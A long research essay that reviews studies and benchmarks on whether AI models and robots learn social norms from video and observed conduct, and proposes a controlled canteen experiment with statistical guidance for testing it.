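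Before this extra training, both models' answers favoured animal welfare on 48 of 50 questions. The experiment therefore shows what strengthens or weakens a view that pretraining has produced, but not which text produced it. To find out, researchers could pretrain one model on text without moral commentary and another on text without descriptions of conduct, then compare their estimates for the 555 scenarios. This would be expensive, and the two kinds of text would be hard to separate because phrases like "pushed in" both describe and judge conduct.

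### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model that predicts norms accurately may still not follow them. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial differences between the values six language models stated and the actions they chose. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the values models express also differ from their behavior in the dialogue they write, even when they reason explicitly.

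*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models follow norms while doing something else. It gave them everyday errands in 550 simulated scenes, with a picture of each scene from the agent's point of view. The agent could complete each errand by following a norm or breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or walking straight across the road. When the instructions didn't mention the norm, the models completed the errand in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the instructions stated the norm, the models followed it in 63.8%.

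Some of the failures are debatable. Without a reminder, no model ever washed a dish it had used or returned a shared object. A housemate who behaved this way would be rude, but an agent might reasonably assume that someone who wanted the dish washed would have said so. The results for private rooms are harder to excuse. The models avoided these rooms in 0.7% of trials without a reminder and in 71.3% when told the rule.

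Zhao and colleagues gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, several kinds of help. Without help, it followed the norm in 21.6% of trials. Giving it five general norms from a database raised the rate only to 24.5%. Giving it a written description of the relevant objects and people in the scene, without mentioning any norm, raised the rate to 67.1%, nearly as high as the 70.4% when the model was told the rule.

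Gemini 3 Pro could therefore often work out the right norm once someone described what mattered in the picture. For a model that already knows many norms from text, training on video may help most by teaching it to recognise when one applies. Such training wouldn't prevent every breach, because the three models broke the norm in more than a third of trials even when the instructions stated it. When the norm was stated, they most often failed by pursuing either the errand or the norm at the expense of the other.

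## What machines have learned about norms from observed conduct

Gemini 3 Pro needed a written description of what mattered in a scene, but robots can move among pedestrians without using language. People keep a certain distance from strangers, tend to pass on one side, and walk around groups instead of through them. A camera can record all of this, so pedestrian behavior is the most promising place to look for norms that machines have learned from conduct.

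### Keeping a distance

In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on 33.8 hours of first-person walking tours filmed in 12 cities. Vision programs turned each 20-second clip into a map of the walkable ground and the paths of the people nearby. A simulated robot then practised crossing the map while the recorded people walked exactly as they had in the video. It gained points for approaching and reaching its destination and lost points for collisions. The system contained no language model, and nobody labelled the walkers' behaviour as polite or rude.

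The fully trained robot reached its destination in 92.6% of trips through cities it had never seen. Wang and colleagues also compared several versions that trained for less time.

| How the robot trained | Reached its destination | Hit a pedestrian | Time within 1.2 m of someone, per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in the replayed video | 91.4% | 4.4% | 0.19 s |
| The same, with a quarter of the video | 81.8% | 13.5% | 0.28 s |
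| Imitating the person with the camera | 55.3% | 32.1% | 0.46 s |
| Practice, with a penalty for coming within 1.2 m | 85.0% | 11.5% | 0.42 s |

Imitation alone worked badly because a robot that only copies has no example to follow once it drifts off the recorded path. With practice, a robot learns to recover from its mistakes. The video still mattered, since robots that practised with more of it hit fewer people.

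The robot also rarely came within 1.2 metres of anyone, which is roughly the edge of personal space in the anthropologist Edward Hall's scheme. This may be only a side effect of avoiding collisions. The replayed pedestrians couldn't step back or glare, so the robot got no feedback on whether it had come too close.

Oddly, a penalty for coming close made the robot spend more time close to people, perhaps because a robot that hesitates to squeeze past people is more likely to get caught among them. A fixed distance also describes the norm poorly. *Walking with Robots* (2026) points out that the right distance varies with the situation, culture and person, and that in a narrow passage it may be fine to come close on one side but not the other.

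Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, came closer to learning from people how much distance to keep. They trained a program on recordings of robots that human operators had driven among real pedestrians, without using a language model or rewards. The program learned to predict an operator's whole path instead of one step at a time. In five-second test clips, its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 1.28 metres, compared with 1.39 metres for the operators and 1.10 metres for a program that copied them step by step.

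But the operators were trying to show how a robot should behave, so somebody had already decided which conduct was worth copying. Ordinary footage doesn't come with that decision. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also relies on conduct chosen for copying. Its simulated robot learned to wait for an oncoming person at a narrow crossing from only 15 demonstrations, without a written rule about giving way, but experts provided those demonstrations.

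### Choosing a side

In *ACME*, a collection of robot and pedestrian recordings from five countries, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. They add that people rarely write such rules down, so video may be a better source than text here. The preference is also easy to measure. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) calculates the percentage of encounters in which a robot passes on each side.

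Wang and colleagues don't report this percentage. There is little recent evidence that robots can learn from footage which side people pass on locally. In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a robot whose users can choose its passing side, its distance from people and how readily it gives way. The robot learned from demonstrations, but a program with hand-written rules produced those demonstrations. Schaible and colleagues do cite a 2018 study by Johnson and Kuipers in which a robot learned which side to pass on by observing pedestrians.

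In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), groups of ten simulated drivers learned to avoid one another on a grid. Some groups settled on driving on the left and others on the right. A newcomer then had to join nine drivers who already shared a side. Copying a small sample of their moves wasn't enough to drive well, so the newcomer combined the sample with practice. Practice could teach it how to drive, so the sample only had to show which of the two workable conventions the group used.

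A robot can also pick a side without learning a norm. In *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025), robots practised with a simulated pedestrian and learned to choose a side early, in one case only to get past as quickly as possible. To show that a robot has learned a local convention, developers would need to train it separately on film from Berlin and film from Tokyo, and check that it picks a different side after each.

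### Walking around groups

People usually avoid walking through a group. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* (Albeaik, Alsallum and Alrished, 2025) analysed recordings of 59 groups in one place and 206 in another, and found that outsiders respected the group's space in 93% and 91% of cases. These figures leave out intrusions that occurred while a group was forming or breaking up, when the group itself moved around someone, or when two groups met. If we count those too, someone entered the space of 15% of the groups in the first place and 23% in the second. A learner would therefore have to recognise these exceptions to see how consistently people follow the rule.

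Albeaik and colleagues explicitly assume that whatever people do often is acceptable. The assumption is reasonable for groups on a pavement, but not for Cialdini and colleagues' littered garage. The study also can't show that anyone minds an intrusion, because it measured where people walked and not how they reacted.

Robots have had more trouble respecting groups than keeping their distance. According to *TAGA* (2025), many learning-based methods treat each pedestrian separately and cannot represent a group. *TAGA* addresses this with a group-avoidance layer that needs no training. Schaible and colleagues also report that respect for groups was harder for their robot to learn, because nothing in its input marked who belonged together.

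Distance can also be a poor measure of whether a robot has disturbed a group. At two of the sites in Marpally and colleagues' collection, people walked with a suitcase-shaped robot and recorded each time they said "Excuse me". They often said it when nobody was very close, for example after crossing the empty space between people who were talking. A robot scored only on its distance from the nearest person could cross the same space and get a perfect score. Saying "Excuse me" is a small piece of moral commentary, and it identifies a breach that would not be apparent from positions alone.

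### Why these norms suit observation

Walking norms are unusually easy to learn by watching, partly because they come up constantly. Wang and colleagues' training videos contain about 2,700 pedestrian tracks per hour, and each can show how people share space. Whether someone follows or breaks these norms also depends largely on where people are and how they move, which cameras record best.

A robot that learns only the descriptive norm will usually do what the injunctive norm requires, mainly because most people obey social norms. It can do this without learning that people would object to anything else. Many breaches also hinder the robot itself. For example, a robot that walks on the wrong side keeps meeting people head-on. These results show that a robot can learn to behave acceptably in a crowd from observed conduct, but they don't show that it has learned what people disapprove of.

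The difference matters more when breaking a norm saves time. Wang and colleagues' robot earns points for progress but isn't penalized for rudeness. If the recorded walker had gone around two people taking a photograph, the robot might well go between them, because they can't react and the direct route is shorter.

In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot that stays off lawns and doesn't jaywalk, even where those routes are physically passable. They argue that imitation misses the causes behind such conduct. They supplemented two million paths from internet video with 1.2 million samples in which people had outlined the socially acceptable ground, 825,000 explanations written by a language model, and a reward for staying on acceptable ground. On one measure of social compliance, their robot scored 82.5%, against 36.1% for CityWalker, an earlier system that relied heavily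 on internet video. The two systems differ in many other ways, including how much simulated and robot data they used, so the comparison can't show how much the labels and explanations helped.

### A community with made-up rules

A robot can handle pedestrian norms well without knowing which parts of people's behaviour matter to others. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which learners do need to know this. They read messages instead of watching video, but their problem is similar because they have to pick out an enforced rule from everything else that a group does.

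The community consists of two agents running on the language model GPT-5 nano, and the newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. All three answer difficult multiple-choice questions. They exchange answers and reasons over three rounds and can revise their answers each time. The newcomer benefits from seeing the others' reasoning, but they share it only if the newcomer's message follows the community's norm. Otherwise they reply "No response" without explaining why.

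Wynn and colleagues made up 48 norms so that the newcomer couldn't already know them from its training text. One norm requires every message to include a star emoji. Others require messages to have fewer than 30 words, begin with the invented word "gramblix" or use "velmish" in place of "a". Over 50 questions, the newcomer at first mostly watches the other two talk and later mostly takes part, so it can learn from both their conduct and their refusals.

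In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues used the much more capable Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Its instructions didn't mention a norm, so it may have failed partly because it didn't connect the silence with its own wording. Three-year-olds, by contrast, readily see a rule in a single deliberate act.

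Wynn and colleagues then added a module that rewrites the newcomer's message before sending it. They tried four designs.

| Module | How it decides what to change |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Reads the community's conversations and makes the message consistent with them |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down the rule it thinks the community follows, then edits the message to fit |
| Theory of Mind | Keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe and expect, and uses them to revise its guess about the rule |
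| Contrastive | Compares the community's messages with the newcomer's rejected ones |

All four designs helped, but the results varied widely. Messages followed the norm on average about 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B running the module, 35% with GPT-5 nano and 36% with Qwen3 8B. Norms that required one small addition, such as a symbol, were the easiest, at 61%. Those that required a word an exact number of times were the hardest, at 17%. Some of these failures may have little to do with identifying the norm, because a model can correctly infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount.

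Direct Edit did best overall, at 61%, although its instructions never mention a norm and it never has to infer one. It only makes the newcomer sound like the others. Its success also depended on details as trivial as which word the norm required. With Qwen3 8B, it began messages with the required word 62% of the time when that word was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax".

### Copying the quirks as well

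In the next experiment, individual members of the community also had quirks. For example, everyone had to use a lightning-bolt emoji, but messages might also contain a star, the word "side" or the word "velmish". Nobody enforced these quirks, so a newcomer that understood the norm could leave them out.

The newcomers copied the quirks anyway, and the combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied more quirks. Many copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. In the lightning-bolt example, the Theory of Mind module inferred that all four features were compulsory. In another case, the Contrastive module missed the real norm, a star, and incorrectly identified "velmish" as the community's requirement. The two modules that gave the most weight to refusals copied somewhat fewer quirks.

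The messages contained evidence that could have distinguished the required feature from the quirks, because each quirk belonged to one agent and the community kept talking to agents who lacked it. But copying everything is reasonable when it carries no penalty, because a newcomer that is unsure which feature the others require can include all four and be certain of getting an answer.

Wynn and colleagues therefore gave the newcomer a reason to leave out the quirks. They limited its messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the community quirks that took many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet alone would take up about half the limit. A newcomer that knew the sonnet was optional should have left it out and kept the words for the norm and the answer.

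Instead, both norm-following and accuracy fell sharply for nearly every combination. Gemma 4 31B, which had followed norms best, lost more than half its performance on both measures with all four modules. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the quirks and ran out of room for what mattered.

The evidence for that conclusion is partly indirect, because it rests on the losses being largest for the combinations that had copied the most quirks earlier. Long quirks could also have made the norm harder to find, since a small emoji is less noticeable in a message that begins with a sonnet. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's messages would show how much of the loss came from copying. To measure the rest, the researchers could give the community the long quirks but tell the newcomer the norm.

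### How children differ

Children overimitate too, but Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues in which preschool children copied pointless actions more selectively when copying meant a material loss. This fits the earlier finding that children leave out unnecessary steps when the aim is efficiency. A child who thinks that tapping a box is part of the proper way to open it can still skip the tapping to avoid losing a sticker.

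Even so, children aren't necessarily better than the models at telling norms from quirks. The three-year-olds in the snail shell experiment took one person's odd behaviour for a rule, much as the models did with "velmish". The clearer difference is that children can weigh a supposed rule against something else they want. But we can't compare the size of the effects, because no child took part in the debates and opening a box is far simpler than rewriting an argument to fit a word limit.

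### How far the result carries over to video

The newcomer's small size is a weakness of the experiment, but it probably doesn't explain the copying. The module makes the final changes to the wording, and it can run on a larger model. Within the range Wynn and colleagues tested, models that were better at following norms copied more quirks, so a modest increase in ability might make the problem worse. The best models available in late 2026 are well ahead of those used for the modules and might do better, although the stronger models in NormGym also struggled to work out hidden norms.

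A bigger difference is how the models learned. They responded after reading a few conversations, which didn't change the models, while video pretraining changes a model gradually over thousands or millions of clips. With only two people to learn from, one person's quirk can make up half the evidence. In Wang and colleagues' 91,261 pedestrian tracks, one man's habit of walking along the kerb would have little effect. More footage should therefore reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of habits that nearly everyone shares.

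Norms about wording are also unusually arbitrary. A learner couldn't guess from a lightning bolt that a community would insist on it, whereas a robot might guess from the physical situation that people don't want it to block a doorway. The experiment is therefore most informative about conventions that a learner can't work out from their purpose, such as which side to walk on or whether to take off your shoes. In one respect, the models had an easier task than a viewer would, because the community refused to answer after every breach, while people in Milgram's queues often let one pass.

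Robots that learn by practice might drop quirks that hinder them more readily than these models did. If the person filming a walking tour often swerves to look in shop windows, Wang and colleagues' robot gains nothing by doing the same, because swerving delays it. But the same pressure would remove a norm that slows the robot down, unless breaking the norm also disadvantages the robot.

Some common measures of success even reward copying quirks. In *HumAIN*, Song, Le and colleagues (2026) judge a robot's planned path partly by how closely it matches the recorded one. By that measure, a robot that reproduces a driver's pointless swerve scores higher than one that goes straight.

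A video version of *Reading the Room* would need a norm about physical actions. Suppose people in a filmed office tap the door frame before entering the kitchen, and their colleagues turn away from anyone who forgets. One employee also spins before going in. The footage should include many people who tap without spinning and are still welcomed, or a viewer couldn't tell that the spin is optional. It should also show both movements clearly, so that failing to see them isn't mistaken for failing to understand the norm.

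After training on this footage, a simulated robot would have to fetch coffee from the kitchen within a time limit tight enough that spinning would make it harder to finish. The researchers would count taps and spins separately. They would also tell a second copy of the robot about the tapping rule, to check that it can tap the frame and still finish in time. Ideally, the robot would not include a language model, which might have already learned that offices have rules. The employees also shouldn't react to the robot during the test, or it could learn the rule from their reactions instead of from the footage.

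## Testing whether a model learned a norm from video

If a vision-language model watches the film from the bus stop and calls the man who walked to the front rude, it may have learned the norm from text and used the video only to recognise a queue.

Published tests usually compare a model's answers with and without access to the footage. The comparison measures how much the footage helps with those questions, but not what the model learned from earlier training on video.

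Even when a model trains on pictures, it may learn about norms from the words attached to them. Zhao and colleagues, who gave models the simulated errands, also trained a model to name the norm that applies in a scene. They used 1,100 generated images with target answers written by GPT-5.4, which was given the rule. The training changed only the language part of the model, not its vision encoder. The model's output was correct for 67.3% of 550 new scenes, but it had learned from sentences that stated the norm.

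### The same questions with and without video

EgoNormia is the best-known attempt to separate what a model sees from what it already knows. Rezaei and colleagues wrote its 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. In one clip, the camera wearer's hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The model must choose the wearer's best next action from five options, then the best justification from another five. The correct action is to get to dry ground first, rather than keep away for safety or wade in to help.

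The models answered under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the questions and options, which gives a blind baseline. In the second, they also received Gemini 1.5 Flash's description of the scene. In the third, they received frames from the video, one per second and without sound. The table gives the percentage of questions on which selected models chose both the right action and the right justification.

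| Model | No video | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1 | 36.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | – | 53.7 |

People scored 92.4%. Always choosing the option in the same position would have scored 25.3%, higher than any of these models scored without the video.

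The blind scores are low partly because Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. Suppose a test starts with 1,000 questions and a model answers 600 of them correctly from the text alone. If the developers delete those 600, the model's blind score falls from 60% to about zero, although it knows as much about norms as before. The filter makes sense for testing how well models understand a scene, but the resulting low blind scores can't show that text teaches models little about norms. Developers who filter a test this way should also publish the blind scores from before filtering.

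The written descriptions are better evidence of what text contributes. o3-mini saw no frames, but its score rose from 15.0% to 41.5% when it was given the descriptions, about what Gemini 1.5 Flash scored with the video. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote those descriptions but scored only 14.7% when answering from them. So the descriptions contained enough information to answer at least two in five questions, and a model's success depended heavily on how well it could reason about text.

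The best scores came from video, so Rezaei and colleagues argue instead that language can't fully capture things like spatial relationships and visible emotions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 15 points lower with a description than with the video. But Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the descriptions, and a more capable model might have left less out.

To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. More than 70% of the errors were normative, such as choosing an action that made no social sense or prioritizing the wrong norm. Fewer than 25% were errors of perception. This suggests that the models usually identified what was in the scene but reasoned badly about the norms. But Rezaei and colleagues count misunderstanding the situation as a normative error, which blurs the line between the two categories. A model's written reasoning also may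 not show how it reached its answer. In Zhao and colleagues' errands, describing what mattered in the scene helped Gemini 3 Pro almost as much as stating the norm, so noticing the relevant facts was a large part of the difficulty there.

### Scores from 2026

All the scores in the table date from 2025. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 543 EgoNormia questions about scenes with someone else present. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action on 66.9% of them and GPT-4o on 56.7%. GPT-4o scored only 45.1% on the full set, so these questions may be easier, or the way of asking them may have helped. We therefore can't measure progress by comparing Gemini 3 Flash's 66.9% with the 58.9% that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored on actions in 2025.

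Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with an action by another person in the scene. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and it chose the new option on 51.6% of the questions. When the new option described an action from an unrelated video, accuracy fell only to 62.6%. The model seems to have favored conduct it could see, much as the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiment copied quirks. But it may have chosen the option because it matched the picture best. Doing what someone else is doing is also sometimes reasonable.

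To rule out that last possibility, Jung and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about photographs in which copying someone in the scene would clearly be a mistake. For example, a viewer standing behind home plate at a baseball game can act as the umpire but not as the batter. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 39.2%, while a person who answered 200 of the questions scored 94.5%. Fine-tuning five open models on an existing set of first-person data lowered their average score from 29.9% to 18.2%. Although these questions test roles rather than norms, a test of norms should also offer an action that someone in the scene is already performing, to catch models that copy.

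Some of EgoNormia's answers are also disputable. People who reviewed them for *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) often objected that the answers neglected safety and coordination. In one clip, the camera wearer is still mowing a lawn, but the answer marked correct is to rake up the clippings. Rezaei and colleagues offer a verified subset of 200 questions, which may have fewer such problems.

NoRA has models watch a clip, propose what to do next without multiple-choice options, and support the proposal with facts and reasons. A program then compares their responses with answers that people wrote. GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models, with 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three people who tried 30 of the clips averaged only 0.257 for how closely their chosen actions matched the written answers, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.370 on the same measure across the benchmark's 190 clips. The low human score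 shows that someone can score badly by choosing a reasonable action that isn't among the written answers. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 has better judgement, because people and models worked under different conditions.

### Breaches on television and in comic strips

VideoNorms tests the narrower skill of judging whether characters follow or break a stated norm. The model receives the norm along with a 15-second television clip and a transcript, so a correct answer can't show that the model learned the norm from video.

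VideoNorms (Varimalla et al., October 2025) originally reported that models detected breaches less well than compliance, but the revised version no longer lists this among its main findings. The result is hard to interpret because compliance is much more common in the clips, and a model that always answered "follows" would get every case of compliance right and every breach wrong. In the 542 items on which annotators agreed most, characters follow the norm in 63.7% of the American cases and 82.9% of the Chinese ones.

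VideoNorms scores models from 0 to 100, giving breaches and compliance equal weight. By my calculation, a model that always answered "follows" would score 38.9 on the American clips and 45.3 on the Chinese ones. LLaVA-Next-Video scored 39.0 and 45.3, so it probably gave that answer almost every time.

Varimalla and colleagues also tested another model, InternVL3.5, on the same clips with and without the speech.

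| What the model received | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Video and transcript | 71.5 | 56.4 |

On the American clips, InternVL3.5 did nearly as well with the transcript alone as with the transcript and video together. Characters in these shows talk a lot, so a model can often tell from the dialogue whether someone has been rude. On the Chinese clips, it did best with silent video. Varimalla and colleagues speculate that the Chinese transcripts were less accurate, or that the Chinese characters conveyed more through gesture and gaze. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Removing the speech from the test also didn't remove what InternVL3.5 had already learned from text.

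Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, compared text with pictures more directly. They took five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and keeping one's place in a line, and had GPT-4o write six short stories about each. In some, a character follows the norm, and in others, a character breaks it and is ignored, advised or scolded. GPT-4o then turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. For each version of each story, five models answered eight questions, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly from the text and 83.58% from the comics.

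All five norms are common in text, so the models must have known them. They lost about 12 points because they had to recognise the events in drawings, some of which were unclear. Praise, for example, was hard to make out. Two outside evaluators, who each checked the stories about one norm, also agreed slightly less with the official answers for the comics than for the text.

In this study, the models did better on breaches (median accuracy 95.8%) than on compliance (90.6%), the reverse of the original VideoNorms finding. Four of the six versions of each story contain a breach, and in three of those somebody comments on it, whereas most of the VideoNorms television clips show people behaving properly. Whether a model seems better at spotting breaches may therefore depend largely on which cases the test contains.

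### What a picture adds to its caption

Models don't always apply what they have learned from text to pictures. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' responses to moral dilemmas presented as text, captions or images. The models strongly preferred saving humans over animals and the young over the old when the dilemmas were in text, but these preferences effectively disappeared with images. A model that fails a video test may therefore have learned the norm and answer correctly when given a description of the same scene in words.

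Pictures can also contain morally relevant information that captions leave out. In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) studied 2,941 photographs that people had rated from blameworthy to praiseworthy, and for how strongly they related to concerns such as care and fairness. They used CLIP, a popular model, to turn each photograph and its caption into lists of numbers. They then fitted a simple formula to 80% of the photographs and used it to predict people's ratings of the rest.

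On average, the formula explained 43% of the variation in ratings when it used the captions and 63% when it used the photographs. Using both was barely better than using the photographs alone. The photographs therefore contained a good deal that the captions missed. However, a program wrote the captions, and careful human descriptions might have narrowed the gap.

This still doesn't isolate what a learner could get from images alone, because CLIP trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Captions on similar photographs may partly determine how it represents a photograph of a soldier hugging a child. Researchers could repeat the study with an encoder trained without text, such as the one in V-JEPA 2. If its numbers predicted the ratings as well as CLIP's, language would have contributed little to how CLIP represents the scenes. Even then, the formula would have learned from people's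 ratings, not from the images, which scenes people condemn.

### Models that learned without text

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model trained only on video learned social norms. Wang and colleagues came close with a walking robot that contained no language model, but they measured collisions and distances. We therefore have no direct answer to whether video alone can teach a model what people disapprove of.

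NormGym, the simulated world with hidden norms, did include agents that had never trained on text. Li and colleagues trained a separate one from scratch for each norm, over a million steps of trial and error. These agents could complete every errand when nothing penalised breaches or collisions. With penalties, the better of two designs completed the errand without a breach in only 12.7% of tests in a familiar layout and 2.0% in a new one.

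The agents did best on norms about where they may go, such as which door to use, but their success rate on these norms was 44.4% in the familiar layout and only 8.3% in a new one. An agent that had learned "leave by the left door" should have done better in another shop. These agents seem to have learned which squares to avoid in one particular room. They learned from their own penalties and not from watching, so they don't show what video can teach. But a test of video-trained agents should also include unfamiliar places, to check whether they learned the norm or only the layout.

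### A test with invented norms

A better test would use footage of a norm that nobody has written about. For example, in a canteen with two pillars in the middle, people carrying a blue tray might be allowed to walk between the pillars, while anyone with a yellow tray must go around. A language model can't know this rule in advance, so researchers should check that the model does no better than chance on it before training on the footage.

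In the film, people walk between the pillars equally often with each colour of tray and move in the same way, but only the yellow trays draw objections. A learner that goes by how common each act is could not tell them apart. The researchers should swap the colours for half of the models, in case a model already associates yellow with warnings.

Each model trains on one of four versions of the footage.

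| Version | Evidence that people mind about yellow trays |
|---|---|
| Silent, with neutral faces | None |
| Silent, with reactions | Frowns and shaken heads |
| With speech, and neutral faces | Remarks such as "not with a yellow tray" |
| With speech and reactions | Both |

Removing a frown from footage is harder than muting the soundtrack, so it would be simplest to generate the scenes by computer and change only the faces. A model trained on the version with no evidence should score at chance. If it does better, something else in the footage reveals the answer, perhaps nervous looks from the people with yellow trays. A model without any language might still learn from the speech, but only from its tone. Researchers could check this by adding a version with the same tone of voice but meaningless words.

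The canteen example also needs a case where most people do something others disapprove of. Suppose 70% of customers leave their empty cups on the windowsill, and someone frowns each time. The other 30% take theirs to the counter, and nobody frowns. This is like the littered garage, except that the camera now records the disapproval. A learner should expect the next customer to use the windowsill, because that is the descriptive norm, but should also expect someone to frown.

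Finally, the canteen scenario needs a harmless habit, such as tapping the tray before sitting down, just as the office scenario has an employee who spins. Li and colleagues added such a habit to tests of eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly. The model still succeeded every time on six of them, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

### Measuring prediction, classification and conduct

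The researchers should test every model in a different canteen with different people, and measure three abilities separately.

To measure prediction, researchers stop a clip just after someone has walked between the pillars, before anyone nearby can react. They then give a model trained on video two continuations, one with a frown and one with a neutral face. If the model has learned the norm, the frown should produce a smaller prediction error when the person's tray is yellow than when it is blue.

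Classification means sorting the scenes into permitted and forbidden ones. A vision-language model can answer in words, but a model without language needs a small added program that reads its internal numbers. This program learns from labelled examples, and the labels could teach it the norm the researchers are testing. They should therefore train it on scenes about some invented norms and test it on scenes about others.

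Testing conduct requires the model to control an agent with its own errand, such as carrying lunch to a table. In NormGym, the shortest route in every test breaks the norm, which is useful because an agent that ignores the norm can't comply by luck. Some errands should also involve blue trays, for which walking between the pillars is fine. Otherwise an agent that always goes around the pillars would get a perfect score. As in the office test, a second copy of the agent should receive the norm directly.

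A model that only predicts video needs an added controller before it can do an errand. If the developers reward the controller for going around the pillars, it will learn the norm from that reward. They could instead use other norms to train the controller to avoid whatever the model predicts people will object to. The agent could then follow the tray norm only if the model had learned from the footage that people object when someone breaks it.

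A model can learn to judge whether others are breaking a norm without learning to follow norms itself. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm, it still never completed an errand without a breach when tested on norms it hadn't trained on. Training it to choose permitted moves raised its success rate only to 2.0%, while training it on both tasks raised the rate to 13.7%. The higher rate apparently represents only 7 tests out of 51, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that recognizes violations will avoid committing them.

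### How many scenes the test needs

Suppose a model classifies 400 scenes, half permitted and half forbidden. Guessing would give about 50%, and the uncertainty around a score near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

or about 5 points either way. (The 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.) A model that scores 54% may therefore be guessing, while one that scores 60% almost certainly isn't.

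The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If each model classifies its own set of 400 scenes, each score has a margin of error of about 4.9 points, and the difference has a margin of about 7 points (4.9 × √2). Scores of 58% and 64% could therefore come from equally good models.

It is better to give both models the same scenes. Suppose only the first model is right on 50 of the 400 scenes, and only the second is right on 26. The first model leads by 24 scenes, or 6 points, and the margin of error falls to about 4 points, so it is probably better. The margin falls because both models find the same scenes easy or hard, so differences in difficulty no longer add to the uncertainty.

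All these margins hold only if the scenes are independent, and they won't be if many concern the same norm. A model that has understood the tray rule, for example, will get most of the tray scenes right. If the results for two scenes about one norm have a correlation of 0.2, then n scenes, with m per norm, are equivalent to only n / (1 + 0.2(m − 1)) independent ones. With 20 norms and 20 scenes for each, 400 scenes are equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to nearly 11. With 100 norms and four scenes for each, they are equivalent to 250, and the margin is about 6. The researchers should therefore invent more norms rather than film more scenes of each.

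Researchers should also decide in advance which comparisons matter. Four versions of the footage and three measures give 12 scores. If a model had learned nothing and the scores were independent, there would still be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one fell outside its 95% margin by luck.

In a hypothetical version of the main comparison, three models classify the same 400 scenes about 100 norms. The model trained on silent footage with neutral faces scores 51%, and the one trained on silent footage with reactions scores 67%. The first score is what we would expect if nothing besides the reactions gave the answers away. The 16-point gap is well outside the margin of error, so the reactions taught the second model something about which acts people disapprove of. If the third model, trained with speech as well, scores 82%, the words added information that the faces didn't provide. The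 researchers would still need to repeat the training a few times, because two models trained on identical footage can differ by chance.

### Habit, recognised norm or followed norm

The windowsill and tray tests can show whether an agent has only learned a habit, recognises the norm, or both recognises and follows it.

| Test | Habit only | Recognised norm | Followed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the next customer leave a cup? | Windowsill | Windowsill | Windowsill |
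| Will anyone frown at that customer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which tray between the pillars will draw a frown? | Can't tell | Yellow | Yellow |
| Where does the agent leave its own cup when the windowsill is closer? | Windowsill | Windowsill | Counter |
| Which way does the agent go with a yellow tray when it is in a hurry? | Between the pillars | Between the pillars | Around them |

The first question can't distinguish the three, because every learner should give the same answer.

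Real results may be less clear. An agent might take its cup to the counter but show no sign of expecting frowns. It may have learned something unrelated to the norm, such as that cups fall off windowsills. The researchers could check by moving the cups to a wide shelf that people also disapprove of using. Another agent might go around the pillars only when someone is in the room. It has learned to avoid people's objections, so it may break the norm whenever it is alone. To detect this, the researchers should run each errand in a full canteen and an empty one.

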